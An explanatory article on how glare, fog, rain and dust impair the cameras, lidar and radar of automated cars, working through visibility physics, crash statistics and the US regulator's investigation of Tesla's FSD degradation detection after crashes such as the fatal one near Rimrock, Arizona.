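# How glare, fog, rain and dust cause perception failures in automated cars

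## How automated cars see, and what counts as poor visibility

An automated car uses data from its sensors to steer, accelerate and brake. Most designs have cameras, and many also have lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and radar, which measures it with radio waves. Perception is the part of the driving system that turns the sensor data into a model of the road, the objects on it and the free space between them. Glare, fog, heavy rain, spray, snow and dust all shorten the distance at which perception can detect an object. These conditions are commonly called reduced visibility.

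In reduced visibility, an automated car may keep driving at speed toward something it has not detected, or it may stop in the road because its sensors no longer reach far enough. Both have happened in ordinary traffic in the United States.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records brightness and colour, pixel by pixel. It gives the finest detail of any sensor on the car and is the only one that can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it, for example from the apparent size of a familiar object or the shift between one frame and the next. A camera also emits no light, so it depends on the sun, street lamps and headlights. A low sun shining straight into the lens can do as much harm as darkness.

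Lidar sends out short pulses of laser light, usually in the near infrared, and times their echoes. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after half a microsecond has come from a surface 75 metres away. The sensor repeats this in many directions to build a cloud of points that traces the shapes around the car. Each pulse crosses the air twice, out and back, and droplets or snowflakes on the way reflect some of the light to the sensor too early, an effect called backscatter.

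Radar uses the same echo principle with radio waves, in most cars at a frequency near 77 gigahertz, or a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect). Its resolution is low, and a stationary car can be hard to distinguish from a barrier or sign beside it. But fog weakens radar waves only slightly, because they are far longer than a fog droplet is wide.

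Companies disagree about how many types of sensor a car needs. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses lidar, cameras and radar together, according to Reuters' *Waymo vehicles pull over in California due to fog*. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects. When a car has several sensors, software combines their data into one estimate of the scene, a step called sensor fusion.

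In the classic design, perception produces a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probable type. A prediction stage estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planning stage picks a path and speed that avoid those predicted positions, and a control stage turns the plan into steering and braking. Some newer systems train one neural network to do much of this at once, but they depend just as heavily on the sensors. If perception misses an object, the planner treats that stretch of road as empty. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so it has more than five seconds to respond to an object first detected at 150 metres, but less than two if the object is first detected at 50 metres.

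### Who has to notice the weather

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the six levels, from 0 to 5, usually used to describe how a car and a human divide the work of driving. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, while a human supervises at all times and is responsible for spotting whatever the system misses. At Level 3, the system drives but may ask a person to take over. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within stated limits and must bring itself to safety when something goes wrong, with no human on call. FSD is a Level 2 system, and Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4.

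A system's stated limits are called its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions of weather, place, time of day and traffic in which it is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a cruise control designed for freeways in fair weather. A Level 2 system also has an ODD, but the driver is responsible for staying inside it and decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on or off. A Level 4 system has to monitor its own limits, refuse to start outside them and act when it is about to leave them. Weather complicates this because it changes during a trip. SAE International does not count every brief spell of bad weather as an exit from the ODD, and leaves the Level 4 system to determine when the change is bad enough to end the drive.

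Level 2 drivers must decide whether conditions are suitable for the system, which is difficult because they can see that there is fog but not how far the cameras can see through it. After four crashes of Teslas running FSD, NHTSA told the company in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that the drivers may not have known they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The driver is responsible for achieving this at Level 2 and the system at Level 4. The definition covers a car that stops in its lane as well as one that leaves the traffic lanes and parks.

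SAE International's definition of "system failure" excludes temporary lapses of a Level 2 system that stem from the inherent limits of its design. This matters for crash investigations because a camera-based system that cannot detect the road for a few seconds in glare may not have "failed" under the standard, since the driver is expected to compensate.

### Measuring fog, and why one number is not enough

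Meteorologists measure fog by the meteorological optical range (MOR). The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* defines the MOR as the distance a parallel beam of light from an incandescent lamp travels through air before it falls to 5% of its original strength.

Behind it stands a simple law. Each metre of air removes the same fraction of the light that enters it, mostly by scattering and to a lesser extent by absorption. That fraction is the extinction coefficient, σ. A beam that starts with strength F₀ has, after x metres, the strength

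F = F₀ · e^(−σx)

Setting F/F₀ to 0.05 and solving for x gives MOR = ln(20)/σ. The natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996, which is why the rule of thumb is MOR ≈ 3/σ.

By convention, fog means visibility below one kilometre. The United Nations' telecommunications agency, which uses visibility figures to calculate how fog weakens radio signals, gives typical values of about 300 metres for medium fog and about 50 metres for thick fog (ITU, 2019). The table adds round figures for clear and hazy air for comparison, and applies the formula.

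| Air | MOR | Extinction coefficient (per metre) | Light left after 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 30 km | 0.0001 | 99% |
| Haze | 3 km | 0.001 | 90% |
| Medium fog | 300 m | 0.01 | 37% |
| Thick fog | 50 m | 0.06 | 0.25% |

At 100 metres, a sensor receives roughly half as much light in medium fog as in haze, and almost none in thick fog.

Contrast falls with distance along the same exponential, so the MOR is related to what an eye or a camera can pick out. Fog scatters daylight into the line of sight, which brightens dark objects until they match the background. The physicist Koschmieder showed in 1924 that the contrast of an object against the horizon sky falls as e^(−σx), so a black object one MOR away keeps 5% of its contrast. A grey car in front of a grey road starts with much less contrast and should vanish sooner. Koschmieder put the limit of human sight at 2% contrast, which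 gives a visibility of 3.9/σ, about 30% longer than the MOR in the same air. A "visibility of 200 metres" in a crash report is therefore ambiguous unless you know who or what measured it. At night, visibility is even less closely tied to the MOR, because the distance at which a tail lamp disappears depends on the strength of the lamp and the other lights around it as well as on the fog.

Most weather stations now measure the MOR automatically, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. But a fixed instrument samples the air at one spot, and the calculation assumes the air is the same along the whole path. That assumption is wrong if, for example, there is a fog bank in a dip two kilometres down the road.

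The MOR is an even poorer guide to other kinds of bad weather. The WMO considers its relation to light loss reliable for fog droplets but advises more care with rain, snow and blowing sand. Raindrops are far larger and fewer than fog droplets, and engineers usually start from the rain rate, in millimetres per hour. ITU (2025) guidance on laser links through open air includes methods for both fog and rain. Rain also leaves water on the lens and causes spray behind trucks, which weather stations don't measure. Dust clouds tend to be short and patchy, and their effect depends on the size of the grains and how much of the road the cloud covers. Glare can occur even in clear air. A low sun can swamp a camera on an evening with an MOR of 30 kilometres, and the useful quantities are the sun's angle to the lens and its brightness relative to the scene. The MOR also weights light by the sensitivity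 of the human eye, so the same fog may affect an infrared laser or a radar wave quite differently.

NHTSA defines reduced visibility by its effect on the system rather than in physical units. In the agency's July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the term means circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Darkness that headlights can deal with does not count, nor does rain that wipers can clear. This definition suits an investigation of one manufacturer's cars, but the same fog can count as reduced visibility for one car and not for another, so anyone comparing systems still needs physical measurements.

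### Four different failures

The simplest perception failure is a missed object, such as a stopped car in the lane that the software detects too late to brake for, or not at all. The software can also report a false object. For example, it may mistake backscatter from a cloud of spray for something solid and brake hard, and the driver following may hit the car from behind. Designers have to trade off these two errors, because software set to accept fainter signals will find more real cars in fog but also more false ones.

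The remaining two concern how the system monitors its own condition. Degradation detection is software that estimates, during the drive, whether the sensors still see well enough. If it fails, the car continues at its normal speed and nobody gets a warning in time. NHTSA's file on Tesla's FSD includes a fatal crash on November 28, 2023, among those in which the agency found that the system did not detect that conditions had impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

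A car can detect that its perception has degraded and still cause problems by how it responds. On April 11, 2023, five Waymo cars met dense fog in San Francisco and stopped in the middle of a residential street, according to Autobody News' *Self-Driving Fleet Causes Traffic Disruption on Foggy Morning in SF*. Waymo told Jalopnik for *Waymo Cars Don't Work In Heavy Fog* (2023) that the cars had "determined they should pull over temporarily."

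These failures are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A better sensor may prevent missed objects but do nothing for a car that stops in the wrong place. Tuning a degradation detector involves another trade-off, since triggering early strands more cars and triggering late lets more of them keep driving with impaired perception.

### How human drivers fare

Human drivers also crash in bad weather, so automated cars should be judged against that baseline. The table gives annual US averages for 2019 to 2023 from *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, a summary by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA).

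| Weather at the time of the crash | Share of all crashes | Share of all deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain or mist | 10% | 7% | 2,810 |
| Snow, sleet, hail, freezing rain | 2% | 1% | 407 |
| Fog, smoke, dust, blowing snow | 1% | 1% | 488 |
| All adverse weather, crosswinds included | 12% | 9% | 3,807 |

More crashes happen in rain than in fog, smoke and dust because rain is more common. But crashes in fog, smoke and dust are much deadlier, with about 15 deaths per 1,000 crashes, compared with 5 in rain. Deaths in these low-visibility crashes rose by 17% between 2019 and 2023, while deaths in snow and ice fell by 28%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS for Road Weather Safety*.

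Older official publications give a much higher share. FHWA's *Making the Investment Case for Road Weather Forecasting and Decision Support Services* attributes 22% of crashes to weather, but that figure includes crashes on slick pavement as well as crashes during bad weather. The narrower figure is better for studying perception, though it still includes many cars that skidded in the rain when the road ahead was clearly visible.

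These shares don't measure risk. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV notes that a weather type's share of crashes depends partly on how often it occurs and how many people it keeps at home. Determining whether a robotaxi handles fog better than a person would require knowing how far each drove in fog.

People are seldom as cautious in poor visibility as the stranded Waymo cars were. Most slow down a little and keep driving. According to the FHWA, low visibility lowers speeds on US freeways by only 10 to 12%, and heavy rain lowers them by 3 to 16%.

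The statistics do not record glare. Of the 36,297 fatal crashes that NHTSA lists for 2024, 87% happened in "normal" weather, and these would include a crash in which low sun blinded the driver on a clear evening.

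## Establishing whether poor visibility caused a crash: the US investigation of Tesla

A crash in fog may have another cause, such as a sleeping driver or software that detected the other car in time but misjudged its speed. To attribute a crash to poor visibility, an investigator has to show that the car or its driver missed something they would have detected in time to avoid the crash if conditions had been clear. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been trying to establish this for crashes involving Tesla's FSD, first in a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) and since March 2026 in an engineering analysis (EA26002).

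### Six questions and the evidence for them

In November 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for a set of records on each crash, and it expanded the list in a July 2026 letter. Investigators can use these records, together with evidence from outside the car such as witness accounts and weather records, to answer six questions.

| Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Was the system engaged? | Vehicle logs, software version, the manufacturer's crash report |
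| What was the visibility? | Onboard video, witnesses, weather records, position of the sun |
| When did the hazard become detectable? | Video, matched to the car's speed and position |
| What did the system detect? | Annotated video, a recreation of the driver's display, the path the software planned |
| When did it warn the driver? | Number and type of alerts, time from the last alert to the crash |
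| Could the driver still act? | Time remaining, braking and steering records, speed at impact |

Police at the roadside usually can't tell whether a driver-assistance system was on, but investigators can find out from the car's logs. They also need to count crashes in which the system was on within a set time before impact, because the driver may grab the wheel a second before the crash or the system may hand back control.

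Onboard video is the most direct record of visibility, but a washed-out picture proves only that the camera could not make out the road. The driver may have seen better or worse in the same sun, so investigators also need evidence from outside the car. Weather station records help little if the fog or dust was local, but they can calculate where the sun was at the time of the crash.

NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, offers a precedent for the third question. The agency reviewed 956 crashes. For 446 of them, its staff analyzed in detail onboard video, data logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed and braking around a crash. Across the investigation, they saw a trend of avoidable crashes into hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. Comparing the car with an attentive driver works well in clear weather. In fog or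 glare, the driver may also see the hazard late, so the investigator has to estimate how far away the driver could have seen it and how far away the cameras could have detected it.

The fourth question distinguishes perception failures from planning failures. If the logs show that the software correctly identified a stopped truck at 150 metres but the car did not brake, fog is a poor explanation and a better sensor would not have helped. If the truck never appears in the logs, or appears and then vanishes, poor visibility becomes the leading explanation.

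The last two questions come down to arithmetic. A driver who reacts after *t* seconds and then brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. Take a speed of 105 km/h (29 metres a second), a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. The driver needs about 105 metres, which the car covers in 3.6 seconds at its original speed. If the alert comes two seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, the driver spends most of that time reacting and still hits it at more than 90 km/h. A driver who has been relying on the system may well take longer than 1.5 seconds. Impact speed is therefore useful evidence in its own right, because a car that hits something at nearly its cruising speed had almost no effective braking from either the software or the human.

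### The crash near Rimrock, Arizona

The best-documented crash in the file is the fatal one. Arizona police said it happened on Interstate 17 just after 5 p.m. on November 27, 2023, according to an Associated Press story carried by KQED. An earlier collision had blocked the left lane, and two people from a Toyota 4Runner had stopped to help direct traffic around it. A Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene.

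NHTSA dates the same crash to November 28. Arizona is seven hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so just after 5 p.m. on the 27th in Arizona is just after midnight on the 28th in UTC. This may fully explain the discrepancy. An investigator has to resolve such differences before matching a vehicle log to a police report.

The evidence for glare is strong. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* attributes the first collision to blinding sun and identifies the dead woman as Johna Story. The sun sets near Rimrock at about 5:17 p.m. on that date, so it was only a degree or two above the horizon at the time of the crash. The car news site Carscoops reports that video from the Tesla, obtained by Bloomberg, shows direct sunlight hiding the road ahead.

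The same footage shows several signs that something was wrong. A car in the right lane slows down, other vehicles stand on the right shoulder, and a bystander waves at traffic to slow down. The Tesla veered left and then back toward the road before it hit the 4Runner and Story. Its driver told police in a written statement that by the time he saw the stopped cars, he "had no place to go to avoid them."

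The police record is less clear about whether FSD was on. Carscoops notes that neither the officers nor the driver mentioned FSD, Autopilot or any form of cruise control. NHTSA counts the crash as an FSD crash because Tesla reported it under the agency's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving driving automation. Tesla filed the report on June 27, 2024, seven months after the crash. Without it, the fatal crash might have been counted as an ordinary collision in low sun.

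Glare almost certainly contributed to the crash, but how it did so is harder to tell from public evidence. The sun may have blinded both the cameras and the driver, and at least one other driver had already had trouble with the glare at the same spot. The Rimrock crash is therefore weak evidence that cameras see worse than people do. It gives more reason to ask why a car whose cameras could no longer make out the road was still travelling at high speed, and whether an earlier warning would have made the driver slow down before the stopped cars came into view. The alert times, the exact impact speed and the objects the software registered would answer much of this, but they are not public. A trial might have revealed them, but Story's daughter settled her lawsuit against Tesla and the driver on undisclosed terms.

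### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla running FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. On March 18, 2026, the agency closed that evaluation and replaced it with an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

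| | PE24031, October 2024 | EA26002, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4 | 9 |
| Further incidents under review | – | 6 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Newest model year | 2024 | 2026 |
| Injury incidents | 1 | 2 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Fatal incidents | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |

The number of vehicles under investigation rose by a third, and most of the increase seems to come from two model years that NHTSA added. This number measures how many cars a recall could reach and doesn't measure how many have shown the fault. It also overstates how many use the system, since an owner may have FSD and seldom switch it on. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla which of the cars had an active subscription.

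The injury figures for 2026 seem inconsistent because they list two injury incidents but only one injury. NHTSA may now count the fatal Rimrock crash as an injury incident and list its victim under deaths, but in 2024 it counted the single injury crash separately from the fatal one. There may instead have been a second injury crash for which NHTSA has no count of people hurt, or a clerical error. Just Auto reads the figures as one fatal crash and two injury crashes, which would make three in total. The safe reading is one death and at least one injury, in two or three crashes.

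Seven of the nine incidents reached NHTSA through Standing General Order or media reports, and two through Tesla. None came from an owner's complaint, and NHTSA lists no complaints for EA26002. This could mean that owners seldom encounter the problem, or that they don't recognise it, since a driver who crashes in sun glare may blame the glare rather than the car.

The Standing General Order numbers allow at least a rough inventory of the crashes.

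| Report numbers | Status |
|---|---|
| 13781-7181, 13781-7381, 13781-7767, 13781-8004 | The original four, including Rimrock and one crash with an injury |
| 13781-7964, 13781-8977, 13781-9267 | Added by March 2026 |
| No number given | Two further incidents, which came from Tesla |
| 13781-11937, 13781-13211, 13781-13569, 13781-13633, 13781-13693, 13781-13788 | Recent and "potentially related", under review since March 2026 |

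NHTSA's opening document for EA26002 does not match any of these numbers to a place or a type of weather, and outsiders can learn little from the reports themselves. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces an unrelated Tesla report about a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025. It gives the speed (69 mph), the type of road, the other vehicle and the weather ("clear"), but the narrative is redacted as possibly confidential business information. Those fields alone are not enough to answer the last four of the six questions.

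### What NHTSA found

NHTSA's main finding is that in the fatal crash and the others it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Based on the stopping calculation above, an alert that late does very little to help a driver at highway speed.

When NHTSA closed PE24031, it reported that Tesla's responses had revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system again either did not detect the problem or did not give a timely alert. In each of these, FSD either never detected a vehicle ahead in its path or lost track of it. NHTSA's wording applies this finding to the additional crashes, though news reports have tended to apply it to the whole file. The agency does not state how many additional crashes there were or whether they include the two incidents from Tesla in its total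 of nine. The finding is important because it links the cameras' failure to keep track of the vehicle ahead with the software's failure to recognise their poor condition and give a timely warning.

Tesla sent out its degradation detection system as a software update in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It began developing a newer version on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock crash. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the newer version or which cars had it.

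Tesla told NHTSA that, by its own analysis, the newer version of its degradation detection system may have affected three of the nine incidents had it been on the cars at the time. An alert half a second earlier might count as affecting an incident without preventing it. Tesla did not identify a likely effect in the other six. NHTSA evidently took this seriously, because when it opened EA26002 it extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated."

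The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla said that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period. If nobody has labelled a crash with the visibility at the time, a search for low-visibility crashes will miss it. The problem is worst for glare, because weather records don't show it and the car's own software may not have recognised it.

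In a separate inquiry into late reporting, AQ25002, NHTSA gave Tesla a list of Standing General Order reports that may have been late and told the company to explain each one, starting with the date it first learned of the crash. Tesla reported the Rimrock crash seven months after it happened, but the public file does not show when the company learned of it, so the gap alone does not prove that Tesla broke the rules.

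### A narrower defect and a shorter window

NHTSA narrowed its allegation during the investigation. In November 2024, it alleged that FSD failed "to fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility, which would cover a car that recognised fog but drove into it too fast. By March 2026, it alleged only that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

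The narrower version is easier to prove. To show that a car responded badly to fog, investigators would need to define a good response, and people could reasonably disagree about the right speed for a given visibility. Time-stamped records can show whether an alert was late or missing. The narrower version also allows a cheaper remedy, because Tesla might satisfy it with software that detects poor camera visibility and alerts the driver sooner. The earlier wording raised the broader question of whether cameras alone are adequate in fog. That question would return if the software can't reliably recognise glare or dust from camera images.

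NHTSA also changed which crashes Tesla must include. The first letter covered crashes with FSD engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began, and the July 2026 letter shortened this to 15 seconds. At 105 km/h, a car travels 875 metres in 30 seconds and about 440 in 15. A crash in which the driver noticed fog and took control 20 seconds before impact would count under the first definition but not the second. Such a crash provides little evidence about late alerts, so excluding it makes sense for the narrower allegation. Because the definitions differ, crash totals compiled under them are not directly comparable.

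NHTSA's 2024 letter gave detection by the car and an allegation by a consumer as examples of how poor visibility might be identified. In 2026 NHTSA widened the definition in one respect, by adding conditions identified in an assessment after the crash. This closes a gap, because a system that fails to notice glare will not record it, and a search that relied on the car's own detections would overlook many of the crashes in which detection failed.

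### The July 2026 request and the present status

NHTSA's letter of July 2, 2026, contains 24 numbered requests, and the original deadline for answering them was August 12. Failure to respond properly could cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

For each crash, the agency wants the location, the software version, the alerts during that drive, the time from the last alert to the crash, the speed at impact and the available video and logs. Tesla must also state whether particular updates were installed on the car and whether its new method of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, would have improved detection.

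NHTSA also requested information about the system in general, which would help answer questions that single crashes leave open. It asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it appears, and how long it then takes to issue an alert. With those figures, an investigator could estimate whether a typical driver has enough time to react, without waiting for another crash. The agency also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

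Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved their deadline to September 23. The eight include much of what matters most for attribution:

- the crash-by-crash data;
- tests and studies related to the alleged defect;
- the history of relevant software and hardware changes;
- driver alerts and how Tesla keeps drivers engaged;
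- changes meant to reduce false detections and needless braking.

The remaining three cover photon counting, Tesla's internal performance metric of "regressions" and an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us." For all eight, Tesla cited the time needed to find and compile the material. The August deadline still applied to the mileage figures and detection distances.

The investigation still appears to be open. By early December 2026, no recall, closing document or set of answers from Tesla had been made public. Tesla may still have met the September deadline, because companies can request confidential treatment for much of what they submit and file a redacted version for the public. If NHTSA seeks a recall, Tesla may be able to fix the cars with an online software update, without owners visiting a workshop. It planned to do this in two earlier recalls of FSD, both made under pressure from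 the agency, one because FSD rolled through stop signs and the other because it broke other traffic laws.

### Tesla's position

Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive a car on its own and that a human must be ready to intervene at all times. In April 2024, months before the investigation opened, Tesla told NHTSA staff that its owner's manual, in-car display and videos make this clear to drivers. On this view, the driver at Rimrock was responsible for slowing down when he could not see the road, whatever the software was doing.

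NHTSA has not disputed that the driver must supervise, but it objects that Tesla has also encouraged the opposite impression. In an email of May 2024, the agency listed social media posts in which Tesla had promoted hands-off drives and a trip to hospital by a man having a heart attack. In its July 2026 letter, the agency quoted 15 more public statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. Two of them concern visibility: Tesla had posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Elon Musk, its chief executive, had responded to a claim that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions".

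Tesla's argument also has a weakness. The more a system relies on its driver, the more the driver needs to know when the system is having difficulty, and the driver cannot tell this from the view through the windscreen. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the Associated Press in 2024 that the Autopilot investigation had put the onus on the driver, whereas this one concerns whether the system can detect hazards at all. The later, narrower allegation partly returns to the driver's role, since it concerns whether FSD gives the driver a fair chance to act.

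Tesla executives also said on an earnings call in April 2026 that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the problem and was still working with NHTSA, Transport Topics reports. A year earlier, Tesla had said that direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results behind that claim.

Tesla says FSD is ten times safer than human drivers, and US senators have asked for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Even an accurate overall figure would not show how FSD performs in poor visibility. Most driving takes place in good visibility, so a system could have an excellent average and still perform badly in the few minutes a month when the sun shines into its cameras.

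### What nine incidents can prove

To support its allegation, NHTSA needs to show that the degradation detection system fails to detect common conditions or warns too late. The allegation does not involve a comparison with human drivers, and a single crash with complete logs can show that such a failure happens. Glare or airborne obscurants were present in nine incidents, which makes a freak event unlikely, particularly since Tesla's analysis found that its newer software might have affected only three of them.

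The nine crashes cannot show that FSD is more dangerous in poor visibility than a person driving the same car, because the distances that FSD and human drivers have covered in such conditions are not public. If Teslas running FSD had covered one million kilometres in fog, dust and strong glare, the rate would be nine crashes per million kilometres, but if they had covered 100 million, it would be 0.09. Dividing nine by the 3.2 million vehicles doesn't give a useful rate either, because most of those cars may have spent little or no time in such conditions with FSD on.

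NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode since July 2024, with FSD and manual driving listed separately. This will help, but the request doesn't call for a breakdown by weather or glare. Someone would still have to estimate how much of the driving was in poor visibility, perhaps by matching the cars' routes and times to weather records and the position of the sun.

The count of nine crashes is also uncertain because of chance. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over the same exposure is about four to 17. That range assumes that Tesla found every crash, which NHTSA doubts. Any missed crashes would raise the true count, but FSD wouldn't necessarily compare worse with human drivers, because their crashes in low sun also go unrecorded as low-sun crashes.

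The way NHTSA selected cases also limits the conclusions. It looked for crashes in poor visibility, so the file omits every drive on which FSD recognised fog in time and the driver took over safely. Nobody can calculate from the nine failures how often the system succeeds. To work that out, NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms by the software that triggers the alerts.

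## Estimating what cameras lose in glare, fog, dust and rain

A camera can only detect an object that differs visibly from its background, and bad weather reduces that difference mostly by adding unwanted light. Fog and dust add light in the air ahead of the car, and a low sun adds it at the windscreen and inside the lens. Engineers can make a fair estimate of many of these losses of contrast with simple arithmetic before road testing.

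### Fog

Take a dark car at distance x with the foggy horizon behind it. Every metre of fog scatters a fraction σ of the car's light out of the line of sight. It also scatters daylight from other directions into the line of sight, and this added light is called airlight. At the horizon the path through the fog is so long that gains and losses balance. If the horizon has brightness A, each metre must therefore add σA. The brightness I that reaches the camera changes with distance as

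dI/dx = −σI + σA

and the solution is

I = J · e^(−σx) + A · (1 − e^(−σx))

where J is the car's brightness seen from close up. The first term is what remains of the car's own light, and the second is the airlight. The car's contrast with the horizon, (A − I)/A, works out as

C = C₀ · e^(−σx)

where C₀ is the contrast at close range. This is the exponential fall in contrast that Koschmieder found, now known as Koschmieder's law. It assumes uniform, evenly lit fog, and researchers also use it to add artificial fog to clear footage, as *Into the Fog* (2024) does to test software that tracks moving objects.

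The table gives values for fog with an MOR of 100 metres, where σ is about 0.03 per metre. They assume an image with 256 grey levels, with the horizon at 200, the road at 100 and a dark grey car at 80. The last column also assumes that the car is 1.8 metres wide and that the camera has 1,280 pixels across a 100-degree view.

| Distance | Contrast left | Black car against horizon | Dark grey car against road | Car's width in the image |
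|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 94 levels | 9 levels | 39 pixels |
| 50 m | 22% | 45 levels | 4 levels | 19 pixels |
| 100 m | 5% | 10 levels | 1 level | 10 pixels |
| 150 m | 1% | 2 levels | 0.2 levels | 6 pixels |

The grey car is the more realistic case, and it is almost invisible at 100 metres. At 105 km/h, a driver needs about that distance to stop, so a camera in this fog can't reliably find a stopped car in time.

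Software can amplify the remaining contrast, but it amplifies the noise too. Light arrives at random, so the count in a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons varies by about 100 (the square root), or 1%, from one frame to the next. At 150 metres the black car's contrast is no larger than this 1% noise. Averaging over many pixels reduces the noise, but a distant car covers few pixels.

### Glare

Glare occurs when the camera points close to the sun. Even near the horizon, the sun is thousands of times brighter than the shaded rear of a car in front of it. The pixels that receive the sun's image fill up (saturate) and give the same reading however much more light arrives, so that part of the image loses all detail.

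Stray sunlight hides more of the image than saturation at the sun's disc, which covers only half a degree of the view. Some sunlight reflects between the glass surfaces of the lens, and dust, scratches or a greasy film on the windscreen scatter more of it. This casts a bright veil over much of the image, often with streaks and ghost spots. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency-vehicle lights affect driver-assistance cameras, notes that such flare can occur even when the light source is just outside the frame.

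The veil of stray light in the lens reduces contrast much as airlight does. Suppose the road has a brightness of 100 and a car on it 80, a difference of 20%. If stray light adds 400 to both, they become 500 and 480, and the difference shrinks to 4%. Fog has little effect on nearby objects, but the veil reduces a car's contrast as much at 20 metres as at 200.

A sensor's dynamic range limits how much exposure control can help. This range is the ratio between the brightest light the sensor can record without saturating and the faintest it can distinguish from noise. With a range of 1,000 to 1, an exposure short enough to preserve the sky around the sun makes the shaded car too dark to distinguish from noise, and a longer one saturates the sky and perhaps the road. Sensors that combine long and short exposures can reach about 1,000,000 to 1, which solves much of this problem. They still record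 the stray light, because it mixes with light from the road before reaching the sensor.

At Level 2, low sun is especially dangerous because it impairs the driver and the camera together. The driver looks through the same windscreen in nearly the same direction, and the eye also scatters light internally. Suppose that in ordinary daylight the system misses one hazard in 1,000 and the driver misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss one hazard in 100,000. Now suppose that in low sun each misses one in ten. If they tend to miss the same hazards, both miss nearly one in ten, and the driver's supervision adds very little. A driver can at least lower the visor, put on sunglasses or move their head, and above all slow down.

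### Rain, dirt and dust

Falling rain usually reduces visibility far less than fog does, and even in heavy rain the meteorological optical range (MOR) is often several hundred metres or more. Water on the glass does more harm than rain in the air. A drop 3 millimetres wide on the windscreen, 5 centimetres in front of the lens, covers an angle of about 3.4 degrees, compared with about one degree for a car 100 metres away. The drop is far out of focus, so it blurs that part of the image rather than blocking it with a sharp edge, and it refracts light from elsewhere in the scene into the lens.

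Wipers clear the glass in front of a forward camera, but a car travelling at 105 km/h with one sweep every five seconds covers about 145 metres between sweeps. The blade also crosses the camera's view, and worn blades leave streaks that scatter light from headlights and the sun. Side and rear cameras usually have no wiper.

Spray from a truck combines both problems. A dense cloud of droplets moves with the truck and surrounds the car behind it, and the water coats the car's windscreen with road dirt. Once dry, this film scatters sunlight as described above. Snow and condensation can also block a lens without the software detecting it. In January 2025, according to a Tesla change log in NHTSA's files, the company made the front-camera visibility check stricter for Summon, a feature for moving a parked car, because the check had missed some of these cases.

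Dust follows the same law as fog, but the cloud is often short, so the loss of contrast depends on the extinction coefficient σ multiplied by the length of the cloud along the line of sight. Twenty metres of dust with σ = 0.1 per metre leaves e^(−2), or about 14%, of the contrast of everything behind it, whether 30 metres away or 200, provided that the dust is about as bright as the background. The air on both sides may be clear, so a car can lose most of its view within a second or two. Dust also absorbs more light than water droplets do and tints the image brown, a colour shift that may be rare in the software's training footage.

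### Headlamps in fog

At night, light from the car's own headlamps crosses the fog twice, once to reach an object and once to return. In fog with an MOR of 100 metres, an unlit object 50 metres away returns only 5% as much headlamp light as it would in clear air. For a tail lamp at the same distance, 22% of the light reaches the camera, because it crosses the fog once. A broken-down car without lights is therefore much harder to detect than one with its hazard lights on.

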